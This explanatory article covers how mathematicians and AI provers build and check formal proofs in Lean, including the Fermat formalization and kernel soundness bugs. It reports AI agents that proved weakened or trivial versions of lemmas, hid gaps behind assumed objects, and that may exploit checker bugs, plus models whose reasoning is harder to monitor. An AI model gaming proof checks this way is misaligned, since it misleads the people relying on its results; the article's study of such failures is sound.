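# How mathematicians and AI systems work together on formal proofs: visible steps, human guidance and the discovery of errors

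## What does it mean to write a formal proof together with an AI?

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a computer language, with every step explicit enough for a program to check. Most proofs, including those in journals and textbooks, are informal. They are written in prose for human readers and leave out whatever a competent reader can supply, and confidence in them depends on authors, referees and later readers having checked them carefully. Mathematicians wrote formal proofs for decades before AI systems could, but few took it up because it was so laborious. Since 2025, AI systems have taken over much of the writing. A mathematician can now give an AI system a paper, a plan or a few sentences of advice and get back thousands of lines of code that pass the check.

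### Lean, its kernel and its library

Most of this work happens in Lean, a proof assistant that combines a language for formal proofs with a program that checks them. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. There are other proof assistants, such as Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq, but Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Thomas Hales led the formalization of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of equal balls, one of the largest formalizations before AI.

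While a proof is under way, Lean keeps a list of goals. Each goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the assumptions available for proving it. The author works on the goals with tactics, which are commands like "rewrite this using that equation" or "split this into cases". A tactic can finish a goal, replace it with smaller ones, or fail. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

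The tactics build a detailed object called the proof term, which a small core program, the kernel, then checks. According to Lean's language reference, a bug in a tactic can therefore at worst produce a confusing error message, never an incorrect proof. This check also makes AI output usable. It is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the tactics, and it fails if the proof cites a lemma that does not exist or skips a case.

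Lean has a shared library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib, and people review everything before it is added. A proof that needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started the library in 2017. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a good part of graduate mathematics and some research topics. If a proof needs something that Mathlib lacks, somebody has to build it first.

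### A small example: the sum of two even numbers

In prose the proof takes three sentences. Let *a* and *b* be even natural numbers. Then *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m* for some natural numbers *k* and *m*. So *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is even.

The formal version has to begin earlier, with the definition of "even". Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, proves the same theorem in its chapter on quantifiers. The version here uses more lines to make the steps visible.

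```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The first line defines a number *n* as even if there exists a *k* with *n* = 2*k*. The theorem then takes two natural numbers and two hypotheses, with the names `ha` and `hb`. After the colon comes the conclusion, and after `:=` comes the proof, which at this stage is only the word `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In a typical editor the code stands on the left and a panel on the right shows the current goal:

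```
a b : Nat
ha : IsEven a
hb : IsEven b
⊢ IsEven (a + b)
```

Everything above the sign `⊢` can be used in the proof, and what follows the sign is still to be proved. The editor also warns that the declaration uses `sorry`, which matters because `sorry` rests on an axiom that can prove any statement, true or false. Lean's *Axioms* chapter describes the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so a `sorry` in a lemma the theorem uses still shows up.

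Next comes the plan. A formal plan of this kind, with the intermediate statements written out and their proofs left as `sorry`, is a skeleton:

```lean
theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  have key : a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
    sorry
  exact ⟨k + m, key⟩
```

The two `obtain` lines give names to the numbers that the hypotheses promise. The `have` line states an intermediate claim, `key`, and the last line offers *k* + *m* as the number that makes *a* + *b* even, with `key` as the reason. With the cursor on `sorry`, the panel shows a smaller problem than before:

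```
a b k : Nat
hk : a = 2 * k
m : Nat
hm : b = 2 * m
⊢ a + b = 2 * (k + m)
```

Lean has already checked something here: if `key` is true, the theorem follows. Whoever fills the gap does not need to think about evenness any more, only about one equation. To finish, the author replaces `sorry` with a single tactic:

```lean
    rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]
```

This line rewrites the goal three times. A reader who moves the cursor along it sees *a* turn into 2*k*, then *b* into 2*m*, and then the right-hand side multiplied out. Both sides are then identical, so Lean closes the goal. The warning disappears and the panel shows that no goals remain.

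The single word `omega`, which calls a built-in procedure for linear arithmetic, would also fill the gap, but it would not show the reader why the equation holds. The kernel accepts either one, and it does not check whether the definition is sensible. If the first line had used `∃ k, n = k`, every number would count as "even", and the kernel would still accept the theorem after a small change to the proof.

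### Who does which job

Writing a formal proof involves choosing definitions, stating the theorem, finding an argument, breaking it into pieces, filling in missing equations and judging whether the result is what was wanted. On a research theorem, different people and programs can do these tasks, and collaborations vary a lot in who does what.

In 2024, AI still did only a small part of the work. Scientific American's *Mathematicians’ Newest Assistants Are Artificially Intelligent* described a tool from the California Institute of Technology that suggested one tactic at a time. The user pressed a button, saw several possible next lines, and picked one. In 2026, AI provers (AI systems that write formal proofs) work for hours or days on their own.

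People still often step in over definitions. Even a simple concept can be defined in more than one way. An even number, for example, can be written as *n* = 2*k* or, as in Mathlib's definition, *n* = *r* + *r*. The choice gets harder when the library has no suitable concept. In *Lea*, Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026) describe a mathematician who outlined, in a few colloquial chat messages, a proof of an identity about partitions (the ways of writing a whole number as a sum). The usual argument cuts up dot diagrams, which Mathlib did not define. The AI agent proposed definitions, and the mathematician confirmed every core one before the work continued. Over three sessions the mathematician sent 28 messages, most of them such confirmations, while the agent called on helper agents 38 times. One helper needed real correction because it had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead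 of its target.

"Autoformalization", the translation of informal mathematics into a formal language by AI, covers both translating a theorem's statement and translating its proof, which are separate tasks. Bartosz Naskręcki's 2026 lecture notes, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, emphasize the difference because Lean can accept a proof of a statement that isn't the intended theorem. To address this risk, in Armstrong's *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), the main theorems and key lemmas are written in Lean early and then "frozen" so that the agents cannot change them later.

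The argument usually comes from a published paper, and an AI can choose which one. To formalize a theorem on the equations of fluid flow, Armstrong put several papers with different proofs into a folder, had one agent pick the proof most convenient to formalize, and had a second agent audit the choice. The argument can also change during formalization. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2022) recalls asking each week during the Kepler project whether to revise the mathematics or formalize it as it stood. Revision was the better option until shortly before the end, and it completely transformed the original proof.

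Splitting a proof into lemmas lets many people work on it at once. Hales notes that any formal proof of a lemma advances the project, no matter where, how or by whom it was produced. Human projects in Lean often organize this work with a blueprint, a document that splits the proof into small numbered statements, links each to its formal version and shows which depends on which. Terence Tao observed that contributors to such a project can prove a lemma without fully understanding the whole proof, while mathematicians who do understand it can work on the blueprint without knowing the mechanics of Lean.

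That arrangement was made for human volunteers, but it suits AI provers just as well. *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing research papers, instructs an agent to write a skeleton containing all definitions, lemmas and theorem parts, with `sorry` for each proof, and to check it. This is the even-numbers skeleton on a much larger scale. The agent then submits one job per open piece, in parallel, and each job receives the fixed definitions and the lemmas it may use. If a piece keeps failing, the agent splits it again along the lines of the informal proof. Filling the gaps is now the cheapest part. Armstrong runs up to twelve subordinate agents at a time, most of them on an inexpensive model that gets about 80% of the work right, and has stronger models repair the rest.

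People delegate judging the result to AI less than any other task. A 2026 project to formalize Thurston's geometrization conjecture, a theorem that classifies three-dimensional spaces, used one AI agent to build the formalization and another to review each round. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton--Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture* (2026) still leaves responsibility for the intended statements and their interpretation with the human authors. The software of Patel and colleagues enforces the same rule in its interface. Only a mathematician can mark a result as "audited", and the mark disappears if the statement, or anything it depends on, changes. Lean will also certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, but mathematicians must still judge whether a theorem is interesting.

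Many mathematicians seem to want roughly this split. Patel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Katherine Collins and others in which 81.7% of the students and researchers surveyed preferred full or partial human control over formalization, and 66.7% wanted to set the high-level strategy themselves and delegate mechanical work. How much control a person keeps also depends on the purpose. To find out quickly whether a theorem is correct, Taylor lets the AI run with little input. To explore how a proof or a whole field fits together, Taylor guides the definitions and statements by hand ("semi-autoformalization"). For the deepest understanding of a single theorem, Taylor still recommends that a person lead the formalization.

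### From 20 work-years to a few days

The Kepler project shows how much work a formal proof could take before AI. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced their computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The twelve referees worked on it for years and then quit, exhausted. Hales was frustrated and launched a formalization to settle the matter. It was finished in 2014 after an estimated 20 work-years and came to about half a million lines.

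Hales's 2026 account dates the turn to the following year or so:

- **September 2025:** the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out. Hales calls this only a "quasi-autoformalization", since people had to step in with guidance whenever the AI got stuck.
- **January 2026:** Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering large parts of a standard textbook, in two weeks.
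- **March 2026:** Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions, at about 500,000 lines.
- **May 2026:** a group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 mathematical textbooks.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines generated in 11 days.

Individual mathematicians noticed the change within the same year. Taylor reports that in February formalizing a paper with AI was far from trivial and the code was extremely poor, but that by November both the process and the code had improved dramatically. Armstrong formalized a 145-page paper, written with Vlad Vicol, in about 36 hours, using consumer subscriptions to commercial models.

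Line counts are a bad measure of the mathematics in these projects. Pruning later cut the 24-dimensional sphere-packing proof to about 200,000 lines, so more than half of the original was dispensable. The phrase "little human input" also needs qualifying. Armstrong's agents ran unattended for long stretches, but only after Armstrong had chosen the theorem, supplied the sources and set up the division of work. The steep drop was in the effort needed to fill in proofs.

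Three questions about the joint work remain. The first is whether people can follow the steps that the AI produces. Nobody is going to read all 13 million lines, and readers may still learn very little from a proof that passes the check. The second is whether the AI uses human guidance. A prover that receives a plan might follow it, or might reach the theorem by another route and leave the mathematician's idea unused. The third is whether the work reveals errors. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, recommends formalizing a proof one is unsure of, to see if the argument breaks at some point. When an AI does the formalizing, the success of this test depends on whether the AI reports the break or silently works around it.

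## What does a passing Lean check establish?

All three questions start from code that Lean has accepted, so it matters what that acceptance establishes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who leads a human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks the truth is more subtle than either of two possible reactions. One is that the papers with code must be correct, because that is how Lean works. The other is that the check means little, because Lean had a serious bug that summer and AI systems exploit loopholes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially AI-written code, before calling a theorem correct.

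| Question | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | A person who knows both Lean and the subject |
| Does the code compile? | Anyone with a large enough computer |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A comparison tool, given a statement that people trust |
| Does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel? | Several separate checkers, preferably verified ones |

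Nine days after the post, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had passed all four tests, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Does the Lean statement match the informal one?

A statement in Lean is separate from its proof, and it can compile without being true. Buzzard's example is a definition much like this one:

```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
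  ∀ a b c n : Nat, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is different from *cⁿ*. This is false, though it resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 with *n* = 3 is a counterexample. Excluding only the case where all three are zero would not fix the statement, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Anthropic's formalization has three separate hypotheses that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than 0. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the full statement.

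A false statement like this one causes trouble early, because it has no valid proof and the prover gets stuck. A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author types `a < 0` in place of `0 < a`. No natural number is below 0, so the theorem has no cases to cover, and an AI prover can prove it in one line. Lean would correctly accept that proof. As The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended.

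An expert can judge two lines of code at a glance, but has much more to read when Mathlib lacks the concepts the theorem is about. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, even without a proof of the conjecture.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the finite groups that cannot be broken down into smaller ones, is a harder case because a formal proof already exists. The company Axiom announced a formal proof whose statement takes its definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines in more than 900 files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have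 checked the sporadic groups carefully.

In Buzzard's view, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and a valid proof impossible. But a proof doesn't rule out errors that make the theorem weaker, such as an entry on the list so broad that it includes groups that don't belong. Somebody has to read the definitions to rule those out, even if a tool picks which 5,600 of the 250,000 lines to read.

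In OpenAI's release the mismatch is often much cruder. Of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper instead of the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive result in itself.

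OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete. So the fact that a paper comes with Lean code doesn't show that the code proves its main theorem, and a reader who assumed it did would be wrong about roughly one in eight of these theorems. By mid-November, nobody had worked through the four questions for many of the others, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

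### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means running Lean on all its files and seeing whether it reports errors. Other people need to be able to repeat this, so the code has to be part of a project whose system files fix the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, according to *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who believe they have a proof. In a large project, changing versions can require many repairs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes an assessment by Claude, the AI model that wrote the proof, that upgrading from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, of which 5,672 needed individual repair.

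Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard put them in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all the files on it. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that no claims about the work were possible until the code compiled, and Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled there but took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, as Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026). In principle anyone can repeat the check, but for the largest proofs most mathematicians would have to borrow a more powerful machine.

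A platform can also report a theorem as proved before anyone has compiled the whole proof. Anthropic's agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that splits a formalization into "cards", each with one theorem and its proof. Prove2Me compiles a card against only the *statements* of the theorems it cites, which lets many agents work in parallel. Two cards could therefore, in principle, cite each other and both pass, although neither has a real proof.

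When the last card closed, a Claude agent described the result to the team as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The re-check had to confirm, among other things, that the citations were not circular. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and a day later it built the whole tree as a single Lean project.

### Does the code prove that statement?

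A project can contain the right statement, compile without errors and still not prove it. In the editor, blue double check marks beside a theorem show that the kernel has accepted its proof. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the marks appear even if the proof cites an earlier lemma that contains a `sorry`. Running `#print axioms` on the theorem does reveal such gaps.

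For an ordinary complete proof, the list contains at most three axioms, the same ones Mathlib relies on. `propext` lets equivalent statements count as equal, `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice, and `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a construction merges them. Any other entry needs an explanation. For example, the author may have assumed a known theorem that is too hard to formalize. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) said he would not completely forbid such assumptions, but estimated that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

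A bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much the list matters. In September 2026, a few days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" short enough for a screenshot, with Lean's blue check marks beside it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that one of Lean's low-level text functions had two versions that disagreed, the definition used in Lean's logic and the compiled program that runs for speed. A proof that used both could derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

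The fault was not in the kernel. Lean allows a proof to accept the result of a compiled program without verifying it, but records this as an extra axiom. Here, `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom besides the usual three. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and settled the remaining disagreement within five days.

The axiom list is enough for honest mistakes. It is not enough if the code itself tries to mislead, and Lean gives code a lot of freedom. A project can define new notation, change how Lean reads a statement, or run arbitrary programs while it compiles. The language reference uses the word "malicious" for code that sets out to trick the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. For any proof that might be malicious, The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

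1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in a separate "challenge" file, with `sorry` as its proof. Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows a sample configuration that names this file, the file with the submitted proof, the theorems to compare and the axioms allowed.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which can no longer run any code.
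4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem proved is exactly the one in the challenge file, and it sends the proof through the kernel again, through another checker, or both.

After this, a reader no longer has to trust anything in the submitted files, but still has to trust the challenge file, which comparator takes as given. OpenAI keeps the Lean statement for paper 194 in a folder of comparator challenges. A pass there would confirm a proof of Corollary 5.4 but bring Lech's conjecture no closer to a formal proof. The best challenge file is therefore short and imports only Mathlib, whose definitions people have already reviewed.

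### Does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

All of this assumes that the kernel never accepts a bad proof, but it accepted one in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

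*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that two unrelated bugs let the same expression past both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The kernel skipped a check on part of one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check, but a different gap in the week-old version let the expression through. The developers had already fixed nanoda by then, and they had a fix for the kernel one hour after the formal report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

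De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program, not in the logic behind Lean, and that ordinary Lean code could not trigger it. Triggering it required sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the parts of Lean that would have caught the error. De Moura thinks independent checking still works because the false proof needed a separate bug in each checker, but he says users must keep both checkers up to date.

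Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Lean stores each proof in full so that other programs can recheck it. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. He also suspects that the design contributes to kernel errors, because systems that store proofs tend to put more into the kernel.

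Some contrary evidence appeared two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel, and the AI found several more programming mistakes. De Moura reports that Nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a false theorem already in circulation, so Paulson's historical claim stands. But they show that a second checker can stop an error that the first one lets through.

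It also matters how independent the checkers are. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for that kind of definition was a port of the kernel's.

For years, very few such bugs turned up. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, says that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that AI provers wrote so much that people began to wonder whether one might exploit a bug to avoid the real work. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he calls that worry theoretical so far. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs unless somebody explicitly asked it to.

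As a remedy, Breitner wanted a verified checker, one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote such a checker, con-leche, in Lean, along with the proof. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a way to read Lean's objects as sets so that every accepted theorem is true. A false statement such as 0 = 1 has no such reading, so con-leche cannot accept it.

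This rules out programming mistakes in the checker. It also rules out flaws in Lean's logic if set theory is consistent, which mathematicians mostly take for granted. Hales points to a 1997 paper by B. Werner on the close relation between set theory and type theory. Ordinary set theory can be translated into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory can be translated back into set theory with added axioms for certain very large infinite sets.

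The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could have bugs of its own, as de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the language Rust and proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions go through different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. The approach is also slightly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof. A kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through there too, but this would be a problem only if con-leche were also wrong in a way that matters.

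Since October 2026, Lean has included a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, that checks a project with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But one of the largest AI-written projects has passed 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current approach to external checking does not scale that far.

### How the Fermat formalization did

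Anthropic's proof is a good test of the four questions because people wrote so little of it. The only Lean the team wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents did the rest, and the only mathematical guidance they received was remarks about priorities, such as a request for Mazur's theorem "to be done soon".

The agents also had to write tens of thousands of intermediate statements, and some were false. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before work on it began, which caught several false ones early, but not all. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The second agent rechecked its reasoning and found that it had cancelled a factor on the side of an equation where cancelling is not allowed. Reviews like this save time, but the final theorem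 does not depend on them, since a false lemma could not have been proved.

The statement at the top needed very little human judgement because it is short and the finished project also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from it. The build fails unless the final theorem uses exactly the three standard axioms. Anthropic then ran comparator, which matched the theorem to a reference file that imports only Mathlib and replayed the entire proof through the kernel. Nanoda accepted it too, with small published changes for speed. Buzzard separately compiled the code, ran comparator and reported that "it checks out".

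Fermat's Last Theorem has a formal proof. Buzzard, who was already 99.9% sure that the written proof was correct, says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the formal one. The formal proof does show that AI can now formalize thousands of pages of research literature.

For the many well-known theorems on the way to Fermat, however, the agents often proved only the case they needed. The proof's central argument, for example, works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, which is enough here because an earlier formalization covers the smaller ones. Results by Ribet, Wiles and Mazur also appear in restricted versions, and the project's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the general theorem, as Anthropic acknowledges.

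Some definitions also differ from those in the literature. Asher had one AI agent compare parts of the code with the papers behind it and a second agent check the comparison. In the standard exposition, an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) is "modular" if, among other equivalent conditions, a special curve called a modular curve has a suitable map onto it. The Lean definition instead requires a modular form, a highly symmetric function, whose coefficients match numbers obtained by counting the elliptic curve's points modulo primes.

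Asher found no mathematical error and no theorem in the code that connects the two descriptions. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not need that connection, but anyone who wants to use the formalized result to obtain such a map would have to prove the connection first.

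## In what forms can a prover show its intermediate steps?

A passing check establishes that a theorem has a proof. To follow the argument, or to find out where an unfinished attempt is stuck, a reader also needs the intermediate steps. AI provers can show these steps in six forms, only some of which Lean checks.

| Form | What it shows | What it leaves out | Does Lean check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
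| Reasoning text | Ideas the model tried and dropped | Whatever the model did not write down | No |
| Written proof | The main line of the argument | Steps the writer took to be routine | No |
| Comments in the code | What a passage is for | Any evidence that the comment is true | No |
| Goals at a given line | What is still to be proved there, and from what | The plan as a whole | Yes |
| Skeleton | The intermediate statements | Their proofs | Only the parts already written out |
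| Blueprint | How the statements depend on each other, and which are finished | Whether the prose and the code mean the same | Partly, depending on the tool |

Lean computes the goals itself and rejects any proof step that does not work, so a reader can rely on the goals and the accepted steps. A sentence in a reasoning text or a comment is only a report by the model, and the code still compiles if that sentence is false.

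### Text that Lean ignores

Reasoning text, which a model writes while it works on a problem, can include failed ideas that the finished code does not. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two such texts for one problem, proving that *n*! < *n*ⁿ⁻¹ for every whole number *n* greater than 3. In the first attempt, the model moved between ideas without a clear plan, and the proof failed. The system then proposed three related statements and proved two of them, one of which was the case *n* = 3. With these available, the model looked at *n* = 3, 4 and 5, settled on induction by the thirteenth line, and produced a proof that passed. A reader can see from the two texts where the strategy probably came from.

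The text may be incomplete, however. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. Companies also publish little of the text that does exist. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 came with the prompts and an account of the model's attempts. OpenAI labelled these accounts "reasoning traces", but the paper calls them compressed summaries.

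A written proof is easier to read than reasoning text or code if it is well written. In the October round of First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, the best system solved nine out of ten problems, but expert reviewers gave a third of its answers negative average scores for exposition. Even a well-written proof skips steps. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) formalized a paper on several problems posed by Paul Erdős and measured how much one of that paper's proofs had skipped. About 62 lines of prose became roughly 84 statements in Lean. One "routine calculation" became about 14 lemmas, and the phrase "an induction gives" became 22 statements that construct a probability space. Most of the expansion came where the paper relied on standard probability and analysis, and much less came where it wrote out the number theory.

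Comments in the code can record information that Lean cannot check. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) formalized part of a famous result in quantum complexity theory in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. In their printed version of the main theorem, two comments mark where the Lean conditions differ from the published ones. One parameter has to be at least 400 times as large as the original paper required. These comments help readers who know the original paper, but the code would still have compiled if a comment had wrongly called the conditions identical.

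### Goals and skeletons

The goal panel shows a proof at the finest level of detail, but a reader learns little from it where the author used a tactic like `omega`, which closes a goal in a single step. AI provers often favor such tactics. Zhang and colleagues read their agents' working logs and found that the agents strongly favored automatic search tactics over explicit steps. They had switched off Lean's time limit, so some searches ran until an external limit stopped the whole build. After they restored the limit and gave the agents advice on writing efficient proofs, one agent replaced a broad search with direct arguments about inequalities. The change was meant to save time, but it also leaves intermediate goals that a reader can inspect.

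The AI also uses the goals. When a proof attempt fails, Lean returns a message such as "goal unsolved" and the location of the error. In Baba and colleagues' system, the prover model receives the message, the location and its failed proof before it tries again.

Each goal shows only the current step, so after a few hundred lines a reader who looks only at goals will lose track of the plan. A skeleton shows the plan, but how much of it Lean has checked varies. In the even-numbers skeleton, Lean had already confirmed that the missing equation was enough to complete the proof. In the first draft that LeanMarathon produces, every proof is a placeholder, including the proof of the main theorem, so Lean has confirmed only that the statements are well-formed. The draft can list the lemmas each proof is supposed to use, but nobody knows whether they suffice until the proof is written.

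The number of remaining `sorry`s is also a poor measure of progress. On 29 April 2026, Lu and colleagues' project had only one `sorry` left, in the main theorem, but 114 of the 283 statements in its blueprint were not fully formalized. The agents had often skipped a difficult construction and assumed that the object exists. A lemma with such an assumption compiles without `sorry`, but anyone who uses the lemma has to supply the object.

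Other lemmas had lost part of their content. One was supposed to produce certain operators close to a given measurement. Its early Lean version did not require the operators to be close to the measurement, or even to act on the same space, so the agent used a trivial operator on an unrelated one-dimensional space. Lean accepted this, and the gap was discovered when the next part of the proof required the operators to be close to the measurement.

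Restoring the intended statements raised the number of `sorry`s from one to ten, because it exposed gaps that had been hidden. The last `sorry` was removed on 23 May. The team also wrote a scanner that searches the statements linked to the paper for names typical of unproved assumptions. The scanner was later run on the code from 6 May, which contained only one `sorry`, and flagged 63 declarations.

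### Blueprints and their dependency graphs

The blueprint exposed this problem because it records more than missing proofs. Most Lean projects that use one rely on leanblueprint, a tool by Patrick Massot. Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026), in *LeanArchitect*, describe the usual way to build a blueprint:

1. Mathematicians write a detailed exposition of the proof in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language of mathematics.
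2. They label each definition, lemma and theorem and use the command `\uses` to list what it depends on.
3. Lean experts translate each item, at first with `sorry` for the proofs, and the command `\lean` links the prose to the Lean name.
4. As proofs arrive, somebody adds the mark `\leanok` to the finished items.

The leanblueprint tool turns this plan into a web page and a graph. Each item is a node, an edge shows that one item depends on another, and colours show which items are finished. A contributor can find a lemma that is ready to be proved, and a project leader can see which unfinished lemma is holding up the most work. An AI prover can also write the plan. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a system that starts with a formal statement, generates a graph of definitions and lemmas leading up to it, tries to prove the lemmas and then revises the whole graph. A mathematician can steer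 a prover by changing the plan, for instance in MathCoPilot's editable blueprint.

In the original tool, a command checks that every Lean name in the blueprint exists, but people have to enter the graph's dependencies and completion marks by hand, and these go out of date as the code changes. The graph is wrong if an edge is missing, and a superfluous edge makes people wait for a lemma they do not need. Some projects give the upkeep to an AI. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that compares every link in the blueprint with the code and looks for items that appear in only one of them.

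LeanArchitect takes most of this information directly from the code. The author puts a `@[blueprint]` tag on each item that should appear in the graph. For the even numbers, with the missing equation as a lemma of its own, this could look as follows:

```lean
import Architect

@[blueprint "def:even"
  (statement := /-- An even number is twice a natural number. -/)]
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

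@[blueprint "lem:factor"
  (statement := /-- $2k + 2m = 2(k + m)$. -/)]
theorem factor_two (k m : Nat) :
    2 * k + 2 * m = 2 * (k + m) := by
  sorry

@[blueprint "thm:even-sum"
  (statement := /-- The sum of two even numbers is even. -/)]
theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, factor_two]⟩
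```

LeanArchitect finds that the theorem's statement uses the definition and its proof uses the lemma, and generates the corresponding edges. It marks the lemma's proof as unfinished because of the `sorry`, but marks the theorem's proof as finished because the only gap is in another blueprint item. A reader therefore has to follow the edges down or run `#print axioms` before concluding that the theorem is proved.

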